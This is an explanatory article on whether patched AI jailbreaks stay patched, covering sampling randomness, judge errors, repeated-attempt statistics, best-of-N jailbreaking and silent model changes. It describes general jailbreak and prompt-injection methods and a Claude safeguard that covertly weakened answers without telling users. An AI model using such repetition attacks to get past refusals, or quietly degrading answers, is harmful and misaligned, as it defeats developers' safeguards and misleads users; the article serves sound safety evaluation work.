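# Do patched jailbreaks stay patched when models, prompts and sampling change?

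## What a jailbreak is and what it means to patch one

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for things like instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a company's network. People get around these refusals by wrapping the request in a role-play, translating it into a language with few speakers, encoding it, arguing with the model, or running a program that searches for odd strings of characters that make the model comply. A patch is any change the developer makes to stop a jailbreak it knows about.

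Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both work at AI safety research organisations, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But after an apparent fix, a message that worked last week may fail today while a slightly different one still works. Chat systems also choose their words partly at random, so today's failure may be due to chance.

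### How a chat system produces an answer

An assistant looks like one thing to the user but consists of several parts in a row. The operator, the company that runs the service, writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before everything the user types. In it, the operator might tell the assistant that it works for an airline and should discuss only flights. The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one long text.

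The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it calculates the probability that this token comes next. The system then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature makes the picks more or less random; at zero, the system always picks the most likely token.

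A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other text, by sampling one token at a time. Suppose that after a forbidden request, the model assigns 98% probability to tokens that begin a refusal and 2% to tokens that begin an answer. Nearly all users who send the request will get a refusal, but occasionally one won't. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the first token can determine whether the rest of the reply refuses or answers.

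This process treats the operator's instructions and the user's text as the same kind of thing. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained that a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data and only ever predicts the next token. Developers do train models to rank instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and unusual inputs can disrupt it.

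Many providers also put filters around the model. A filter is a separate classifier that reads the user's input before the model gets it, or the model's output before the user sees it, and can block either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection, which means looking for signs of misuse afterward and acting on them. Anthropic lists similar layers for its Claude Fable 5 model and adds access controls, which limit who can use what.

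A developer can therefore try to stop a known jailbreak by editing the system prompt, by adding or retraining a filter, or by training the model further. Further training changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine the probabilities, and is called refusal training when it aims to make the model decline harmful requests. The first two methods leave the model unchanged, so the jailbreak may still work for anyone who can reach the same model without that system prompt or filter. Offline detection and access controls leave the jailbreak as effective as before, but fewer people can use it, or they lose their accounts sooner.

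A test score for a bare model is little guide to how the same model would perform with filters around it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with downloadable weights for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They expect systems with added safeguards to hold up better than bare models.

### How testers decide that a jailbreak worked

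Maple and colleagues call a plain harmful request the seed prompt, and the same request rewritten with a known jailbreak technique the attack prompt. Sending both to the same model shows how much the technique increases unsafe responses. Across the eight systems they tested, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for seed prompts to 18.65% for attack prompts.

A judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, decides which responses count as unsafe. The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack against three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A rule that counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a success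 rate of 96.0% across the 150 pairings of a request with a model. An AI judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of the final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps anyone carry it out.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a judge's false positives raise the measured success rate, and Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tend to label safe responses as unsafe. These errors can make an effective patch seem to let attacks through, or exaggerate the effect of patching a jailbreak that barely worked in the first place.

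Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which an attack works, but they differ in what they count as a case. Nguyen and colleagues count requests, and a request is a success if the judge marks at least one of the permitted attempts as successful. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) instead divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests ten times each, and 25 of them draw exactly one harmful answer while the rest draw none. The attack success rate is then 50% of requests but 5% of attempts. If a developer measured the first rate before a patch and the second after it, the rate would appear to fall by 90% even if the patch had no effect.

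These rates also don't show how much a single method unlocks. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to help with a wide range of forbidden requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which only get the model to do things that its filters block out of caution. A patch for a universal jailbreak has to hold for every request the method unlocked, whereas a patch for a narrow one has to cover only one behaviour. Retrying a universal jailbreak with a single request therefore tests very little of its patch.

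### Three claims in the word "patched"

A developer that says it has patched a jailbreak may mean that the original prompt no longer works, or that reworded versions also fail. It may also mean, or let people believe, that nobody can get the forbidden help by any method.

Each claim needs its own test. A replay test reruns the original attack unchanged. A variant test runs reworded or otherwise altered forms of the attack. The developer must not have used these variants to build the patch, or the test will only confirm that the patch works on the examples it was built from. An adaptive test lets an attacker who knows about the patch search for a way around it.

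In an invented example, a publisher of detective novels builds a chat assistant that will discuss its books but must never reveal the murderer. A reader finds that when she asks for a page from the murderer's diary, the assistant gives the name in 70 of 100 tries. The publisher collects diary requests from its logs and trains a filter on them to check requests before they reach the model.

- **Replay test.** The publisher sends the reader's message another 100 times and the name never appears. The original prompt no longer works, and the publisher can truthfully say so.
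- **Variant test.** A tester writes 20 new versions, among them a letter home from the murderer, an interview in prison and the diary request in Portuguese. Twelve of them get the name. The filter has learned to recognise diaries, when what the publisher needed was something that recognises spoilers.
- **Adaptive test.** The publisher retrains the filter on letters, interviews and translations until fresh rewordings fail too. An attacker who knows that the filter looks for fiction in the murderer's voice drops the fiction altogether. He asks where each of the ten characters was on the night of the crime, one at a time. No answer names the murderer, but at the end only one character has no alibi.

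The broader claims imply the narrower ones. If no method of getting the name still works, then the original prompt and every rewording of it fail. The reverse does not hold, so a failed replay of the original prompt is weak evidence that rewordings or other methods will fail too. One success in an adaptive test refutes the broadest claim, but an unsuccessful search shows only that this attacker found nothing in the time available.

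Real systems may have a fault like the diary filter's. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts than to the same requests put plainly. One explanation they offer is that the models recognise the features of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it asks for. They haven't confirmed this, and the same pattern could appear if the judge made errors or the models didn't understand the disguised requests. If the explanation is right, these models would do very well on replay tests, but an attacker would succeed more often by asking plainly.

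Developers' statements tend to cover part of the range. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing remained covered, which is replay testing. It also started a new wave of red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the system on the developer's behalf. How close this comes to an adaptive test depends on how much the attackers know about the defences. Anthropic made a narrower statement about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that a new filter blocked the specific technique in one report in over 99% of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. On that evidence, none of those systems was patched in the broadest sense, which is that no route was left.

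### How a model patch differs from a software patch

The word "patch" comes from software, where it often means a definite fix. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C contrasts this with prompt injection, an attack in which a model mistakes text in, say, a job applicant's CV for an instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly, and he warns against lists of blocked phrases because an attacker can reword a phrase endlessly. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user and needs no doctored document, but the problem is hard to fix for much the same reason, which is that the model has no built-in boundary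 for a programmer to enforce.

A jailbreak has no faulty line of code to correct. A model's behaviour is shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so its faults are often harder to identify precisely, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Refusal training lowers the probability of a harmful answer to prompts similar to those in the training set, but only testing can show how similar they must be. A new filter has its own error rate. An edit to the system prompt gives the model more text to take into account.

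Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking AI systems, contrasted them with ordinary software in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*: "You can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He said that after patching a software bug, you can be perhaps 99.99% sure that you have solved it.

Software patches can be incomplete too. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a library that many Java projects use, patched a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the folder meant for them. The new check required a file's destination path to begin with the same characters as the permitted folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but not a file bound for a neighbouring folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name. The maintainers closed that gap only in 2025. The 2016 patch would therefore have passed a replay test but failed a variant test.

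*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), which recounts this case, also reports an experiment on how common such gaps are. The researchers had AI agents repair 101 known vulnerabilities. Once a patch blocked the exploit it was built on, another agent attacked the patched program, and in 41 of the 101 runs it found another working exploit for the same vulnerability. A fairly small AI model wrote the patches, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to human programmers. Some of the new exploits may also be the old one in a different encoding, so the researchers call their rate an upper bound.

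The recorded rate of incomplete fixes is much lower for patches that shipped, mostly in years when people wrote them. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found 1,646 with more than one patch on record, 641 of them because an earlier fix was incomplete. That is about 2.6% of the total, which is best read as a lower bound because a gap that nobody has noticed leaves no second patch to count.

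So software patches fail in the same way as model patches, by fitting the example too closely, though it is hard to say how much less often. But people can eventually locate the fault in software. A programmer can read the 2025 version of the plexus-utils check and work out which destinations it rejects, while nobody can yet read a model's weights like that. Replaying an attack is also simpler in software. Iranmanesh and colleagues could run an exploit against a patched program and record that it worked, that the patch blocked it, or that the run was inconclusive because something else broke. A chat model that samples its words can refuse a prompt once and answer it later, and more attempts give more chances of an answer, so even a replay test has to report a rate.

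## How random sampling changes whether a jailbreak works

That rate estimates p, the probability that a single attempt with a given prompt on a given system gets the forbidden help. If p is 70%, anyone who tries the prompt will soon notice that it works, but if p is 0.1%, nearly everyone who tries it a few times will conclude that it doesn't. A patch that lowers p from 70% to 0.1% is a real improvement, but the prompt will still probably work at least once for someone who sends it a few thousand times.

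### Temperature and seeds

A model gives each possible next token a score. The software around it divides every score by the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities. In the earlier example, where a refusal had a 98% chance and an answer 2%, the odds at temperature 1 are 49 to 1 in favor of a refusal. A temperature of 0.5 squares those odds to 2,401 to 1, and the chance of an answer drops to about 0.04%. A temperature of 2 reduces them to their square root, 7 to 1, and the chance of an answer rises to 12.5%. At a temperature of 0, the reply always opens with a refusal.

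Lowering the temperature can also help the attacker. If a jailbreak makes the model 51% likely to answer, the model will still open with a refusal almost half the time at temperature 1, but never at temperature zero. A lower temperature makes a system more consistent, but it makes the system safer only on prompts where a refusal is the more likely opening.

The random picks come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a list of random-looking numbers. Testers who run a model on their own machines can reuse a seed to repeat a run, or change it to get a fresh one. Users of a chat service normally can't set the seed, and they get a new draw each time they resend a message.

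### Why answers differ even at temperature zero

Even with random sampling turned off, the same prompt often gives different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding combined with server load.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In the post's example, a machine that keeps three digits adds 1,230 and 23.4, gets 1,253.4 and stores 1,250. Every addition can lose digits this way, so the order of additions can change the result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model computes its scores through an enormous number of additions.

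Rounding makes scores differ between runs only if the order of the additions changes. A server processes requests from several users together, as a batch, and its programs order additions differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so a user can send the same prompt twice and get scores that differ in their last digits. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word.

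He's team asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the team switched to programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These programs were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though He blames much of the slowdown on code the team had not yet optimised.

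*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors can also alter the output at temperature zero. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a rounding difference at an early token can change the rest of the chain.

None of this work was about refusals. Rounding should affect whether a jailbreak works mainly when the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. Only measurement can show how common that is.

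### How often refusals change from one run to the next

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. An AI judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial help hedged with warnings, or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once, first among the five seeds at a single temperature and then among all 20 runs.

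| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |

The first column fits He's account. At temperature zero, Llama gave identical text with all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Some of the flips come from the judge, though. For at least 9 of the 81 requests that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, all five responses were identical but the judge gave them different labels.

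Many of the flips are also fairly mild, such as a refusal in one run and a heavily hedged answer in another. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label. If partial help counts as a refusal, so only a switch to or from full compliance is a flip, the figure falls to 11.4%. If partial help counts as compliance, it is 17.8%. The 11.4% figure seems closer to what a user would call a jailbreak that works only some of the time.

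Larsen also asked how far a tester can trust a single response. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of the 20 in 92.5% of cases. Three responses raised agreement to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%. When he compared single responses only with others at the same temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.

These percentages don't show how often a model complies with requests it usually refuses. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, the majority verdict is a refusal, and a tester who sees one refusal agrees with it, but an attacker could use the other three responses. Larsen found 454 pairings of a request with a model, about 13% of the total, in which the model complied fully at least once in 20 runs. For the median pairing among these, he calculates that an attacker would expect to need two queries, which means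 the model complied roughly half the time. These were therefore mostly requests that the model hardly resisted. The 454 would largely exclude requests on which a model complies once in several hundred attempts, because 20 runs are too few to find them.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to jailbreaks of leading models, because Larsen tested only small models and sent only plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak around them. The instability was also concentrated in requests that involved copyright, such as asking for a passage from a protected book. Of these 112 requests, 89.3% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed on a label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that instability is concentrated where it is ambiguous whether a request is harmful. His headline range of 18 to 28% is therefore probably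 too high for requests that every developer clearly forbids.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues studied an attack that sends randomly altered versions of a request until one succeeds. They then sent each successful prompt another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, text prompts worked again in only 30% of attempts, image prompts in 25% and audio prompts in 15%. Among the text models, the average ranged from 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, prompts tended either to work almost every time or to fail almost every time.

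Someone who stops at the first success has often found a mediocre prompt that happened to work on that attempt. A developer who receives a report of such a prompt and tries it once has about a 70% chance of seeing it fail, even with no patch in place.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

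1 − (1 − p)^k.

A jailbreak that works on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

The formula depends on the attempts being independent. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts can differ only because the attacker varies the prompt or because the target or its defences behave randomly. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a system that gives the same output each time therefore amounts to a single attempt.

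Testers who have already stored a batch of responses can count combinations of them instead of plugging an estimated p into the formula. Suppose 2 of 20 stored responses are harmful, and a developer wants to know how often five attempts would include a harmful one. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 responses, and 8,568 of them contain only harmless ones, so the answer is 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 45%. Plugging p = 10% into the formula gives 41%. The formula tends to give too low a result when p is estimated from a small sample, so studies of repeated attacks often use the counting method.

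A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and errs independently each time, 100 refusals have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged harmful requests to small open models, and a rule that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on 100% of the requests. The share was 50% with an AI judge and about 42% in an informal check by hand. The researchers did not determine how many of the extra successes were answers that the model normally suppresses and how many were incoherent text that got past the judge, but their manual check suggests that many were real.

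### Why an average can mislead

Testers usually report p as an average over many requests, but the formula doesn't work on averages. Suppose two models each give harmful help in 1% of single attempts over a set of 100 requests. In the first model, every request has p = 1%. In the second, ten requests have p = 10% and the other 90 have p = 0. A test that sends each request once can't distinguish them. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker will have broken about 63 requests on the first model and ten on the second, and more attempts won't break any others on the second.

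Tests on real systems fall between these two cases. The clearest published figures are for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as a CV, but repeated attempts follow the same statistics as for a jailbreak. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the testers tried to get the agent to carry out five malicious tasks, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

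If every case had a 57% chance of breaking on each attempt, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of them. Fewer broke, so some cases were much harder than others, and CAISI's breakdown by task confirms this. Stealing files succeeded far less often than the average and would have done far more damage than sending the stray email. CAISI therefore advises testers to look at each task separately as well as at the average.

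Later models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model tested by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With a uniform p of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. It therefore greatly overestimates the risk from a persistent attacker, though that risk is still much higher than the single-attempt rate suggests.

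Success rates also depend heavily on the setting. The technology site VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

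Outsiders can do this kind of analysis only if developers publish results for more than one number of attempts. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from mid-2026 found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results at several numbers of attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5. It found no multi-attempt figures from Google or Meta.

### What a run of refusals proves

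If a patched model refuses every attempt, testers can estimate an upper bound on p, the chance that the jailbreak works on a single attempt. The probability of refusals in all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is close to 3/n for large n. If p were above the bound, n attempts would all be refused less than 5% of the time.

| Refusals in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts, if p is at the bound |
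|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column is a worst case, and the true p may well be zero. But the publisher in the earlier example, whose filter blocked all 100 attempts in a replay test, has shown only that the diary request now works less than about 3% of the time. That may be good enough to protect the secret of a detective novel, but it may not be for instructions that could kill people.

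A tester also needs to know how often the jailbreak worked before the patch. If it succeeded in 2% of attempts, 20 refusals in a row would come up 67% of the time even if the developer had changed nothing. If it succeeded in 30%, even nine refusals in a row would be unlikely without a change. A single screenshot doesn't show how often a jailbreak works, so a developer who receives only that has to measure the rate before fixing anything.

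When every attack in a test fails, the result limits the likely success rate only for attempts like those tested. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will meet, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attacks would be about 2.3%. But attackers don't choose scenarios at random, and they will return to any that work. In Gray Swan's more general test, which allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection.

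The programmer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point in June about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 public attempts at prompt injection. If those attempts were draws from a single pool, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison thought that training against such attacks seemed to be making them much harder, but that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed after 6,000 failures. He still advised against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

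### Why more attempts keep breaking more requests

Best-of-N jailbreaking is the best-known attack built on repetition. A program repeatedly sends a harmful request with random changes, such as altered capitalization and scrambled characters, until a judge marks a response as harmful or the program reaches a limit of N attempts. Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each, and checked the flagged responses by hand. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% of the requests worked when sent once without changes, 41% worked with 100 altered versions of each, and 78% worked with 10,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 0% to 50%.

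These were leading models in 2024, and developers have since replaced them. The newer results on prompt injection suggest that an attacker now needs more attempts, though the tests are too different to compare directly.

Most of the gain came from changing the prompt. With 500 attempts per request against GPT-4o, altered versions of the prompt succeeded on 56% of requests, 22 times as many as repeating the original prompt at temperature 1. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, altered versions succeeded on 68%, 3.5 times as many as repetition. The attack also worked at temperature zero, though its success rate was lower, by amounts ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

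A higher temperature helped these attackers, but Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that the models' answers were less coherent at that temperature. The two studies also measure different things. A higher temperature can lower the average chance of compliance, by spoiling some answers that the model would otherwise always give, and still raise the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds.

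Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts roughly as −log S = aN^(−b), where S is the share of requests broken within N attempts and a and b are constants for each model. Under this power law, every tenfold increase in attempts shrinks −log S by about the same factor. By fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models that broke most often.

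The power law is puzzling at first, because the chance that all k attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and so much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each request followed the exponential curve and that the power law appeared only in the average over requests.

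A made-up set of requests shows how this can happen. Suppose a quarter of them have p = 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%. Ten attempts on each request break about 19% of the set, 100 attempts 43%, 1,000 attempts 68% and 10,000 attempts 91%. Each group breaks quickly once the number of attempts is large enough for its p, but each tenfold increase mostly breaks just one more group. Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that, with many attempts, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with single-attempt probability p behaves like p^(b−1) as p approaches zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. They explain that Llama 3 8B, an exception, broke faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, which left no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

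The later part of the curve therefore depends on requests that have rarely or never worked in tests so far, so forecasters have to make assumptions about them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many requests have a p close to zero.

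Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law isn't exact. In his model, the difficulty of requests follows a distribution with fewer extremely hard cases, and the exponent slowly increases with N. He fitted five numbers per model to tests with up to 100 altered versions of each request, and these predicted the results at 10,000. If he is right, forecasts that assume a fixed exponent underestimate how often attacks succeed when N is large, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did for the weakest models. But his evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of his experiments added noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a commercial chat service. Although he found the same structure with ordinary changes to the prompt's characters, nobody knows yet whether it holds for the largest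 models.

His model also separates the number of prompt versions tried from the number of responses sampled for each, which testers tend to lump together. For hard requests, and with only a few responses per version, he finds that roughly only the product of the two numbers matters. Ten versions sampled ten times each would then be about as informative as 100 versions sampled once.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

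A developer has to worry about all its users, who together may send billions of prompts. If 100,000 different prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, although a tester would call every one of those prompts a failed jailbreak.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases from small tests. They first estimated p for each test prompt, instead of recording only whether the prompt worked. Where possible, they calculated p from the probabilities that the model assigned to a particular harmful text, because measuring a very small p by sampling takes a great many responses. They then rescaled the ten highest values of p so that, according to extreme value theory, they should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of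 prompts. Extending the line gives the highest p that a developer should expect among 10,000 or 100,000 prompts of the same kind.

In the main experiments, the prompts asked Claude models for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the value for the worst prompt among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that the rescaled values followed a bell curve, was too low 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the forbidden information. In this test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would work in more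 than half of attempts.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough forecast is more useful than a report that none of 900 prompts worked. The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. That assumption is especially doubtful just after a patch, because the prompts in a developer's logs come from people who were attacking the old system and who will try other prompts once those stop working.

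## Why a second tester may not get the same result

The probability p applies to one prompt on one system, and two people who type the same model name may not reach the same system. A name like Claude Fable 5 covers weights, a system prompt, filters and server settings, and the company can change any of them without telling anyone. When a second tester sends a reported jailbreak and gets a refusal, the cause may be a change between the two tests that was unrelated to the jailbreak, rather than a patch or chance.

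### What can change behind a model's name

Many providers offer snapshots, dated versions of a model that they promise not to change, and shorter names that point to whichever version is current. Someone who uses the short name in March and again in June may be testing two different models. Using a full version name is safer but doesn't guarantee the same model. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The company noted this in its public changelog, but a tester who didn't read it could easily have concluded that someone had patched a jailbreak.

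The case comes from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which also lists changes that no provider planned. Three times in 2025, rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of the Grok assistant on X. That year, faults in Anthropic's servers also made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found the faults. At the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so two people who sent the same prompt in the same minute could have got answers of different quality.

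Users can also change the system, often without thinking of it as a change. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Chauvin and colleagues had to turn reasoning off or try larger and larger reasoning allowances to get any answer from some of the services they tested. A tester who reports only the model's name leaves these changes out.

Even researchers who run the same downloaded weights on their own machines can get different results. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3.1 8B with a program that searches for odd strings of characters. They counted the attack as successful on a harmful request if at least one string worked. It succeeded on 77% of requests with the chat template that Meta recommends, the wrapper that marks where the system prompt and each message begin, and on 85% with the template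 from a popular software library. The rate was 71% when the researchers stored the weights with fewer digits and 47% when they left out the system message. If they used about 100 requests, as many such tests do, chance could explain the gap between 71% and 77% but is very unlikely to explain the gap between 47% and 77%.

### One name, several versions of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that checked each request for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. The response to a flagged request depended on how the user had sent it, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Users of the API, which lets programs send requests to the model, got a refusal unless they had turned on the same fallback.

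Suppose the filter flags a jailbreak prompt. A tester using the app may get a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 and report that the jailbreak works on Fable 5. A second tester using the API gets a refusal and reports that it doesn't. Neither has learned how Fable 5 responds, because the prompt never reached it. The first tester might not notice the switch to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model wrote each answer.

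The evaluation company Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. Someone testing jailbreaks must also choose whether to count blocked requests as refusals, which measures the model and its filters together, or to leave them out, which measures the model only on requests that the filters let through.

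The day after Fable 5's release, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that one of the model's safeguards deliberately weakened its answer when it detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development. The model didn't tell the user, so a tester had no notice to look for. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, someone sending ordinary requests at random would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer, and probably wouldn't recognise it.

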